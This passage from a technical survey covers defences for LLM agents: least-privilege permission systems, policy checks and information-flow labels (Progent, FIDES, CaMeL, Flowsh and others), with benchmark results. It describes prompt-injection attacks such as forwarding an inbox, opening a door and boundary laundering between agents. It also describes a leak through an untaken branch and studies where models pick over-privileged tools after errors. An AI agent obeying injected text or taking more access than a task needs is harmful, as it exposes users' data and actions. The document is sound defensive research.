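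Surapani and colleagues list five levels for such limits: which tools the agent can see, whether it may call a tool at a given step, which arguments it may use, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a helper agent receives. The rule above covers the call and its arguments. The firm could also hide every other tool from the mailer and return only the word "sent" instead of the whole email thread.

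A correct rule can still lose its limits on the way to the mail service. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver any text to anyone. To prevent this, the controls in force must satisfy

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows.

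Either the mail service has to check the recipient and the text, or some component in front of it does.

### Who writes the rules?

The most direct method is for a person to grant each permission. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application arranges its data in a tree, which for a calendar might be years, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading 15 October 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application identifies the permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts those the user has granted. If any remain, AC4A refuses the call. For example, it refuses a call to read 15 to 17 October if the user has granted permission for only the 15th and 16th. The same permissions limit which parts of a web page an agent can use in a browser.

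AC4A relies on users to grant the right permissions and on applications to describe their own calls accurately. Sharma and Grossman point out that an agent with access only to this week's calendar may still learn about next week from an entry marked "weekly". They demonstrated AC4A on tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, but these examples don't show how often it would stop an attack.

Few people would write detailed rules for every request, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them from the user's task. An organisation can add its own fixed rules, which take priority. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call, applying the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

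An agent often discovers what access it needs only as it works. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. One item is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might trick the model into proposing permission to send email.

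Progent checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements about rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Limiting the Slack recipient meets this condition. Adding tools doesn't, whether Alice's list or the injected instruction prompted the change, so Progent asks for approval. The solver can detect that a policy has expanded, but a person or a preset rule must still determine whether to allow the expansion. In the Orchard job, permission to send the finished summary would be such an expansion, and the analyst would approve it along with the text.

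*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. Its system, Conseca, gives that model the user's request, the tool documentation and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails. For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca produced one rule that let the user send email only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and another that forbade deleting email. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a similar approach for coding agents by fixing their maximum permissions before they read any code or tool output.

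This protection prevents the policy from covering anything that depends on untrusted text. Nobody can work out the permissions for "do what my manager's email asks" without reading the email. Conseca's prototype also expresses its limits as text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. For example, a pattern that matches "@work.com" anywhere in an address would also accept "eve@work.com.example.net".

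MiniScope instead fits permissions to a plan the agent has already proposed. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it works out which OAuth scopes contain others, then selects among the remaining options with an integer program, which finds the set of whole-number choices with the lowest total weight. There may be no single smallest set of scopes. Suppose the planner could open Orchard's market forecast with either a scope for all of Orchard's files or a scope for every client's forecasts. Neither scope contains the other, so the choice depends on the weight somebody assigned to each.

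Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that no list of scopes can be precise enough, because the right arguments may depend on results that don't exist yet. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at Citi from their account at Chase. Their system, PAuth, handles the request like this:

1. Both banks receive the signed text of the task.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program.
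3. Ordinary code works out from the program which payment Chase should expect: the Citi balance divided by four, paid to Citi.
4. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it.
5. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. If the agent requests $101, Chase asks the user.

PAuth sets the tightest limits of these systems, but it requires every service to have a language model and see the whole task. It also works better for calculated values than for text that a model will compose, because it can't predict that text. It would probably prompt the analyst about the body of the Orchard email, which is right for this job because the analyst has to approve the text anyway.

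### Choosing the plan before the permissions

Permissions that fit a plan exactly are still too broad if the plan does more than the task requires. Suppose the planner could write Orchard's summary either from Orchard's own records alone or by also searching every other client's records for comparisons. If either summary would be good enough, the task doesn't require access to the other clients' records, even though the second plan does.

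Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. The planner should look for

a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If several plans qualify, it can compare how much data each plan reads and discloses, how much each costs, and how much each requires of the user. If no plan qualifies, it can request a specific extension of its permissions, offer a less ambitious result, or ask the user to clarify the goal.

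Some plans can't be clearly ranked. One might read sensitive files on the firm's own machines, while another sends less sensitive files to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang would then keep both plans and state the trade-off. The planner may also need to look at some data before it can compare plans, so Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising a limited exploration. In the Orchard job, the planner could be allowed to read the records' titles before it requests their contents.

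### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Language models don't reliably choose the option that needs the least access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three standard tools and three with more power than the task needed, and any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones.

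Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The problem got worse when standard tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't stop it from choosing more privilege than a task needed. For Qwen2.5-7B, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Least-privilege training worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0 per cent.

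Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose showing the planner a price for each permission. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a limited time, within an outer limit set by its owner. It pays from a budget that slowly refills, and loses everything it has borrowed if the budget runs out. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

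(total power of the borrowed permissions) × 1 / (1 − φ).

Reading might have a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The fraction φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If one of the three is present, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. If two are present, the multiplier is 3, and the system always refuses the third.

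In one example, a coding agent repairs a public project. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing it costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The agent reads first, borrows write access after finding the fault, and returns both permissions six minutes later. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to eight private repositories. The agent can't publish their contents, even after the access ends, because the session still counts as containing private data. Both examples are simulations with chosen numbers, so they illustrate the design but don't test it.

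The ban on combining all three would also stop the Orchard job, which uses web pages, confidential records and email. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would allow such work only if the owner approves an exception or a trusted step removes the sensitive material. The limits hold whether or not the planner takes prices into account, but only if every credential the agent can use comes through the issuing component.

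A follow-up tested whether planners respond to this kind of information. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a fixed label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10", but didn't enforce anything. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show what the labels changed:

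| What the model received | Powerful tool used before trying all standard tools | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model usually tried each standard tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying a standard tool would have worked. The instruction told the model to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone led to more safe completions than combining it with labels. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but without the instruction it completed only 19.9 per cent of scenarios, mostly because it reported the errors and stopped.

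The benchmark makes every standard tool fail once, so these rates don't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary work. Without failures, two of the Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6 to 8 per cent of scenarios. But even with the best combination, agents still used powerful tools unnecessarily in many cases, so a firm still has to remove those that the task doesn't need.

### How well do the systems work?

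Researchers test many of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. The agent completes ordinary tasks for a user. In attack runs, the data a tool returns contains an injected instruction to do a different task for the attacker. AgentDojo measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how many attacks succeed.

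The table includes SEAgent, which bases its decisions on the history of calls and messages (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*).

| System | Test | Attacks | User's tasks | Interruptions and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many completed as with no defence | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
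| SEAgent | Four benchmarks, including AgentDojo | None succeeded | About as many completed as with no defence | Few false refusals in most tests, little added delay |
| PAuth | 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo | Stopped all 634 unauthorised calls | 100 ran without a question after rewording, 71 before | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks | Stopped an injected request to forward mail in every task but one | 12.0 completed on average, compared with 14.0 with no policy | Refused some harmless steps |

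These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ. Progent's 1.0 per cent assumes a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When people reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. The model's first policy alone, left unchanged throughout the task, cut attack success to 2.5 per cent. The benefit also depends on the agent's model. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5 per cent with it.

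PAuth's perfect score depends on precise requests. One original task was to invite "our new colleague" to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The reworded version gave her name, her address and the two channels. Of the 100 original tasks, 29 left out such details or referred to another document, so PAuth asked the user. Asking is reasonable, but someone still has to supply the details.

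A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion completed 12.2 tasks on average, and Conseca completed about as many. The fixed policy did not stop the injected request to forward mail. Conseca allowed that request only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, in which case the user might have wanted the mail forwarded.

Low attack rates also don't account for harm done through permitted calls. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one valid product over another. A web page could also plant a false market figure in Orchard's summary without causing a forbidden call. Surapani and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents, and recommend measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks.

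### Where should the check happen?

Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but an agent's action passes through several layers of software, and each reveals something different:

| Place | Example | What the check can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Progent | The tool's name and arguments | What a program does once it starts, and built-in tools that bypass the check |
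| Web request | ceLLMate | What a browser agent's clicks ask a website to do | Local files and programs outside the browser |
| Operating-system process | AgentBound | Which files and network connections a program opens | Whether a message sent over a permitted connection is the right one |

A check on tool calls can read Orchard's address and the text of the email, but it is much less useful for a tool that runs commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Limits on the process can stop that code from opening other files, even if nobody has read the code.

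When an agent works through a browser, its tool calls may be only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about the position of a click would mean little. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that ceLLMate instead checks the resulting web request, because the request shows whether the click would post a comment or make a purchase. Website developers have to supply the information that links requests to such actions.

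The firm can combine these checks by having code in front of the mail account compare the address and text with the rule, while process limits stop the summariser's tools from accessing the records. The firm also has to review a tool whenever it changes. If a translation tool starts forwarding text to an outside company, its name and arguments may stay the same, so the old rule would still allow the call. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of what data it may send, who may receive it and what changes the tool may make.

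Like Dantuluri and Sundi, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that agent toolkits don't authorise each call by default, so developers have to add such checks themselves.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The same tool call can be acceptable or dangerous depending on what happened before it. Ji and colleagues describe a smart home where guests can leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the door, and the owner then asks the agent to read the messages aloud. If the agent obeys the message, a check that looks only at the call to open the door would allow it, because the agent is acting for the owner and the owner may use that tool.

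SEAgent gives every agent, tool and database fixed labels, then records calls and messages between them as a graph. It allows a call, blocks it or asks the user, based on policies that describe paths through the graph. A policy could block the door tool whenever a guest's message comes earlier on the path. This method also covers groups of agents, such as those in the ServiceNow case.

Other systems write such rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. Zhou and Zhang cite work by Palumbo and others that applies Datalog policies to a graph of events. For the Orchard job, a simple policy might be:

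```
exposed(A) :- read_web(A).
exposed(B) :- exposed(A), message(A, B).
refuse(B)  :- exposed(B), requests(B, send_mail).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An agent is exposed if it has read a web page or received a message from an exposed agent. Exposed agents may not send mail. The summariser reads web pages and passes its draft to the mailer, so this policy would block the Orchard email. To allow it, the firm would have to add an exception for text that the analyst has approved. Tracking the data itself, instead of the agents that have handled it, could make such rules more precise.

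History rules work only if the monitor sees every relevant step. The OpenAI agents that left notes in a package store would have appeared to be installing packages, unless someone had recorded the store as a path between the agents. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them. The AISI incident doesn't fit the second assumption, because no attacker was involved.

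### Should a language model write the policy?

The main argument for having a model write the policy is that people can't write a separate one for every request. Progent's results suggest that models can do this well when the task is clear. The main objection is that exact enforcement can't correct a bad policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in a tool's results could lead Progent's model to relax its own rules. Progent requires the user's approval to expand permissions, but this gives no protection if the user approves everything. The 2026 paper also notes that people make mistakes in hand-written policies, so those aren't a complete solution either.

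Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes are usually harmless if the system refuses everything by default. A wrong rule will normally block a legitimate payment, and would help an attacker only if it matched the attacker's account and amount. This argument is convincing for PAuth, whose rules specify exact values, but less so for a rule that allows email to anyone at a company, because many wrong messages would match it.

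A model can also judge each call as it happens. This handles unfamiliar commands better than a fixed rule, but the model may read text an attacker wrote. A policy written before the agent reads any outside text avoids that danger, and a person can inspect the policy before the work starts.

### Asking the user

The alternative is to ask the user about each action, but people soon stop paying attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

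An experiment by Anthropic is stronger evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that human testers in the experiment stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent). That share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier model that judged each command automatically stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents outside the laboratory and found that similar problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

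In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users. The classifier clearly performed better than the testers, but it still missed 116 dangerous commands, and Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer without stopping. A sandbox, which confines the agent's programs, gives firmer protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

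Another response is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with about 3 per cent of individual prompts. They may reject plans because they want a different result, but they do seem to read them. Progent's figures also support asking rarely, since only 6 per cent of its policy updates needed approval and human review stopped the remaining attacks. In the elastic least privilege simulation, the owner received one request covering 22 private repositories, which looks much more suspicious during a routine summary than 22 separate prompts would.

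The wording of the question matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that each step of a forbidden sequence can look acceptable alone. It recommends that an approval screen restate what the user wanted, show the exact action and explain what that action would complete. For the Orchard email, the screen should show the address and full text, and warn that sending it will release findings from confidential records. Software should take those facts from the firm's records and the pending message rather than from the agent's explanation, which an injected instruction could have shaped.

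## Can confidentiality and trust labels follow data through a language model?

An approval screen can warn the analyst that an email contains confidential findings only if software has tracked where the text came from. Information-flow control does this with labels that stay on data after an agent has read it. For ordinary code, an interpreter can work out each value's label from the instructions that produced it. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, which processes its whole context at once.

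The safe rule is therefore to label everything a model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies this rule to two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and joining two of them keeps only the readers on both lists. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a join is untrusted if any of the labels being joined is untrusted.

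### One web page and one record

Suppose a single agent does the whole Orchard job. The label on its context changes as it reads:

| What the agent reads | Label of that text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| A web page about the market | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| One of Orchard's records | Trusted, firm only | Untrusted, firm only |

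The firm has two rules for email. The decision to send must be trusted, and every recipient must be allowed to read everything that went into the message. The label never drops while the text stays in the context, so after the third step, any email to Orchard breaks both rules. So does an email to a caterer about lunch, although neither the web page nor the record mentioned lunch. The agent can't even fetch another web page, because the request would go to an outside server.

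This growth of restrictions is usually called *label creep*. As one remedy, Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that finds a subset of the messages in the context with most of the influence on a response, then regenerates the response from that subset alone. The new response needs only the subset's label, although the choice of subset may reveal a little about what was left out. Other designs keep restricted text out of the planning model's context from the start.

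### FIDES: hiding text behind variables

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of this kind called FIDES. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. FIDES handles the request like this:

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email.
2. The tool returns the emails with a label on each field. The dates might be trusted and the message bodies untrusted.
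3. FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the context. If adding a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores that field in memory and shows the planning model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
4. The planning model asks a second model to summarise the variable. The second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable.
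5. The planning model calls the Slack tool and gives the new variable as the text of the message.
6. FIDES replaces the variable name with its contents and label, checks the call against the policy, and then runs or refuses it.

The planning model never receives the emails, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't make it call a different tool. The instruction can still corrupt the summary. If that risk is acceptable, a policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the message.

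In their strictest form, the two conditions in the policy check are:

- Integrity: the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments is trusted.
- Confidentiality: recipients ⊆ readers(a), for every argument a that the call sends out.

A firm can require both conditions or accept either. If it accepts either, confidential data can reach someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

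Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the hidden text. For example, a user might ask the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any of the emails requests one. FIDES lets the second model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. *Constrained decoding*, which limits the words a model can generate at each step, guarantees this format. FIDES also records the format in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted prose. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting's details into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

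A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, but it can still do harm. If the question is whether a client has approved a payment, an attacker needs to control only that bit. A firm therefore has to consider what depends on the answer as well as how much information it can carry.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using injected instructions that named the agent's own tools. Without any defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES running but its policy check switched off, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still choose to read hidden text. With the check on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found no real breach.

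The protection was expensive. These are the percentages of user tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy check | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policy check, one label for the whole context | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy check | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four areas, compared with 42 per cent for the single-label agent and 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. Hiding text in variables therefore recovered only a small part of the performance lost to label creep. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's lead over the single-label agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

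The labels in this test were better than a firm could expect, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and no list of attacked fields exists for real mailboxes. They also left out constrained decoding, because few of the tasks needed it, so the results don't show how safe restricted answers are.

FIDES is designed to provide *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to a public place, but an observer can still learn about the data from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when a secret record mentions a merger, the supplier learns about the merger from receiving the email, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially prevent an agent from calling any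 tool with public effects after reading a secret.

### CaMeL: writing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything from outside. One model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program. For the Orchard job, a simplified program might be:

```
page    = fetch_news("market forecast")
figures = ask_reader("List the growth figures", page)
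record  = read_record("Orchard")
draft   = ask_reader("Write a summary", figures, record)
send_email(to=directory("Orchard"), body=draft)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls a second model, which reads the text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two tags that the interpreter keeps on every value, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it. Before each call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags.

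In this program, `draft` depends on both the web page and the record, so its sources include the web and only the firm may read it. The address depends only on the firm's directory. A policy can therefore allow the address but block the message until the analyst releases the text. An instruction on the web page can change the wording of `figures` and `draft`, but it can't add another `send_email` line.

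Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, alongside an agent of their own called Randori. Both used GPT-5.2 here. There were 16 tasks and nine attacks on each, and every combination ran three times, although some of the CaMeL runs didn't finish:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, of runs that finished |
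|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy check off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy check on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, policy check on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

Most of the protection comes from fixing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a program written for the user's task would contain no call that the attacker could use. The one successful attack on CaMeL was among these 97. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the first model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any of them.

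CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded two successful injections, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo wrongly scored as a successful attack.

### A secret in the branch not taken

The interpreter's tags can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues adapted an example from the 1970s to show how. In this version, `secret` is true or false and only the firm may know which:

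```
tmp = True
signal = True
if secret: tmp = False
if tmp:    signal = False
if signal: send_email("outsider", "yes")
```

If `secret` is true, the third line sets `tmp` to false and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `signal` stays true and keeps its public tag, and the email goes out. If `secret` is false, `tmp` stays true and public, `signal` becomes false, and no email goes out. The outsider learns the secret either way, because CaMeL adds tags only on the branches that the program takes.

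The example shows that the policy check can't be relied on for every program the planning model might write, although an honest request wouldn't call for a program like this one. CaMeL also runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, and the loop doesn't track that dependence, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

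### LLMbda and its proof

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such errors. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a program tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it. A program can also fork a conversation, add untrusted text to the copy and then discard the copy, so developers can build CaMeL's separation of two models within the language.

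Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs with random outputs. Run the same program with two different secrets, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome q. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may stop without a result or never finish. The theorem guarantees that a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, satisfies

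μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

If both runs always finish, all three sets add up to 1 and must be equal, so the observer learns nothing. Otherwise,

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities of getting no result. If the program fails in 2 per cent of runs with one secret and 4 per cent with the other, the probability of any visible outcome can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

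The proof uses a hypothetical interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes secret and returns a blank instead. This interpreter behaves the same for both secrets because it never uses them. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, so its output probabilities can serve as ω.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent, including any code the model writes along the way. It relies on several assumptions:

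- The model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution, given the conversation so far.
- Developers have labelled every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- The data sources are part of the program. In the tests, the bank account was a simulation written in LLMbda.
- An observer can't learn much from whether a program stops, which is doubtful if an attacker can run it many times.

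LLMbda has an instruction for endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that this instruction cannot weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsement does weaken the protection against bad data, and both successful attacks on Randori exploited this. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent endorsed its contents. A version of Randori using another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 36 of the 48 tasks with endorsement enabled and 30 with it disabled.

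Endorsement may also explain much of Randori's lead over CaMeL in usefulness. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't show that more accurate tracking lets an agent do more.

### Keeping labels from one task to the next

An agent with a memory can read a false invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this by storing every result with its label. When the user asks on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice. It uses this to write a complete plan, and ordinary software checks every data flow in the plan before any tool runs. The system retrieves the invoice's contents only while the plan is running, with their original label still attached.

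SPA never asks the planning model to revise a rejected plan, so the model cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes, but a small mistake also ends the task. Under the attack that Girrens and Wang tested, no injection succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2 per cent succeeded on an extended version with several requests in a row. When a later request needed an earlier result, SPA retrieved it in 89.9 per cent of cases with label checks on, and 95.4 per cent with them off.

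### Passing labels between agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent returned the text as untrusted data, and the coordinating agent stored it without reading it. But the coordinating agent's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker.

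Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The ServiceNow attack succeeded for a similar reason, because the second agent couldn't tell that a stranger had written part of its instructions. Multi-CaMeL, the remedy Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each message that one agent sends another into two parts. One part contains instructions, which the interpreter rejects if they depend on any tool's output. The other contains variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can use by name but can't read. The variables keep their tags when they move to the other agent.

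Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering accounted for every success against the agents running CaMeL separately. But most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, and only 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and they note that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in a large public test.

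Multi-CaMeL works only when agents form a tree, with each agent taking instructions from one parent. It doesn't cover agents that share memory or leave messages for one another, as the OpenAI agents did in the package store. It also inherits CaMeL's mistake about branches not taken.

### Labels inside a shell

A tool that runs shell commands is harder to label, because its arguments may not show which files a command will read. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore track the command while it runs. Their system, Flowsh, works like this:

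1. It starts the command in a sandbox with the agent's current label.
2. It monitors which files the command opens and adds their labels. A proxy does the same for data from the internet.
3. Before each network request leaves, the proxy checks whether data with the current label may go to that address. It blocks the request if not.
4. Flowsh holds the command's changes to files in a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies the changes if the policy allows them, and otherwise asks the user.
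5. It stores the final label with each changed file, so a later command that reads the file inherits the restrictions.

The proxy has to act before a request leaves because nobody can take the data back afterwards. The command and every program it starts share one label, so label creep still happens within a command. But files that the command could open don't affect the label unless it opens them.

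Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with sandboxes that asked for approval whenever they couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. The comparison below is with the sandbox that completed the most tasks:

| Test | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-style tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 points lower |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 points lower |

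None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without a user, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. This result is much stronger than one from a test in which the model might have ignored the attack.

### Who may remove a label?

All these systems eventually need someone to release data. In the Orchard job, the analyst can declassify and endorse the summary by approving its exact text, if the firm lets analysts release such findings.

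Some designs give this power to software. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trusted verifier that can change the label on data after checking that the data is safe and relevant to the task. The verifier can also give an agent more access once the agent's recent record produces a high enough trust score, for example 0.98. Such a record is weak evidence that the agent will resist prompt injection, because an agent that has behaved well on a thousand ordinary pages may still follow malicious instructions the first time it reads a page containing them.

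FlowSeal, the system presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model as the judge. Ordinary code records which protected records an agent has read and intercepts every message or shared document. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code gives a separate model only the protected records and the proposed text. That model should answer "SAFE" if the text reveals nothing about the records, even indirectly, and "BLOCKED" otherwise. Releasing protected content requires the owner's permission.

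The judge therefore mainly helps with label creep. It could let an agent that has read Orchard's records answer an email about lunch. It should block the market summary, which would then need the analyst's approval to be released.

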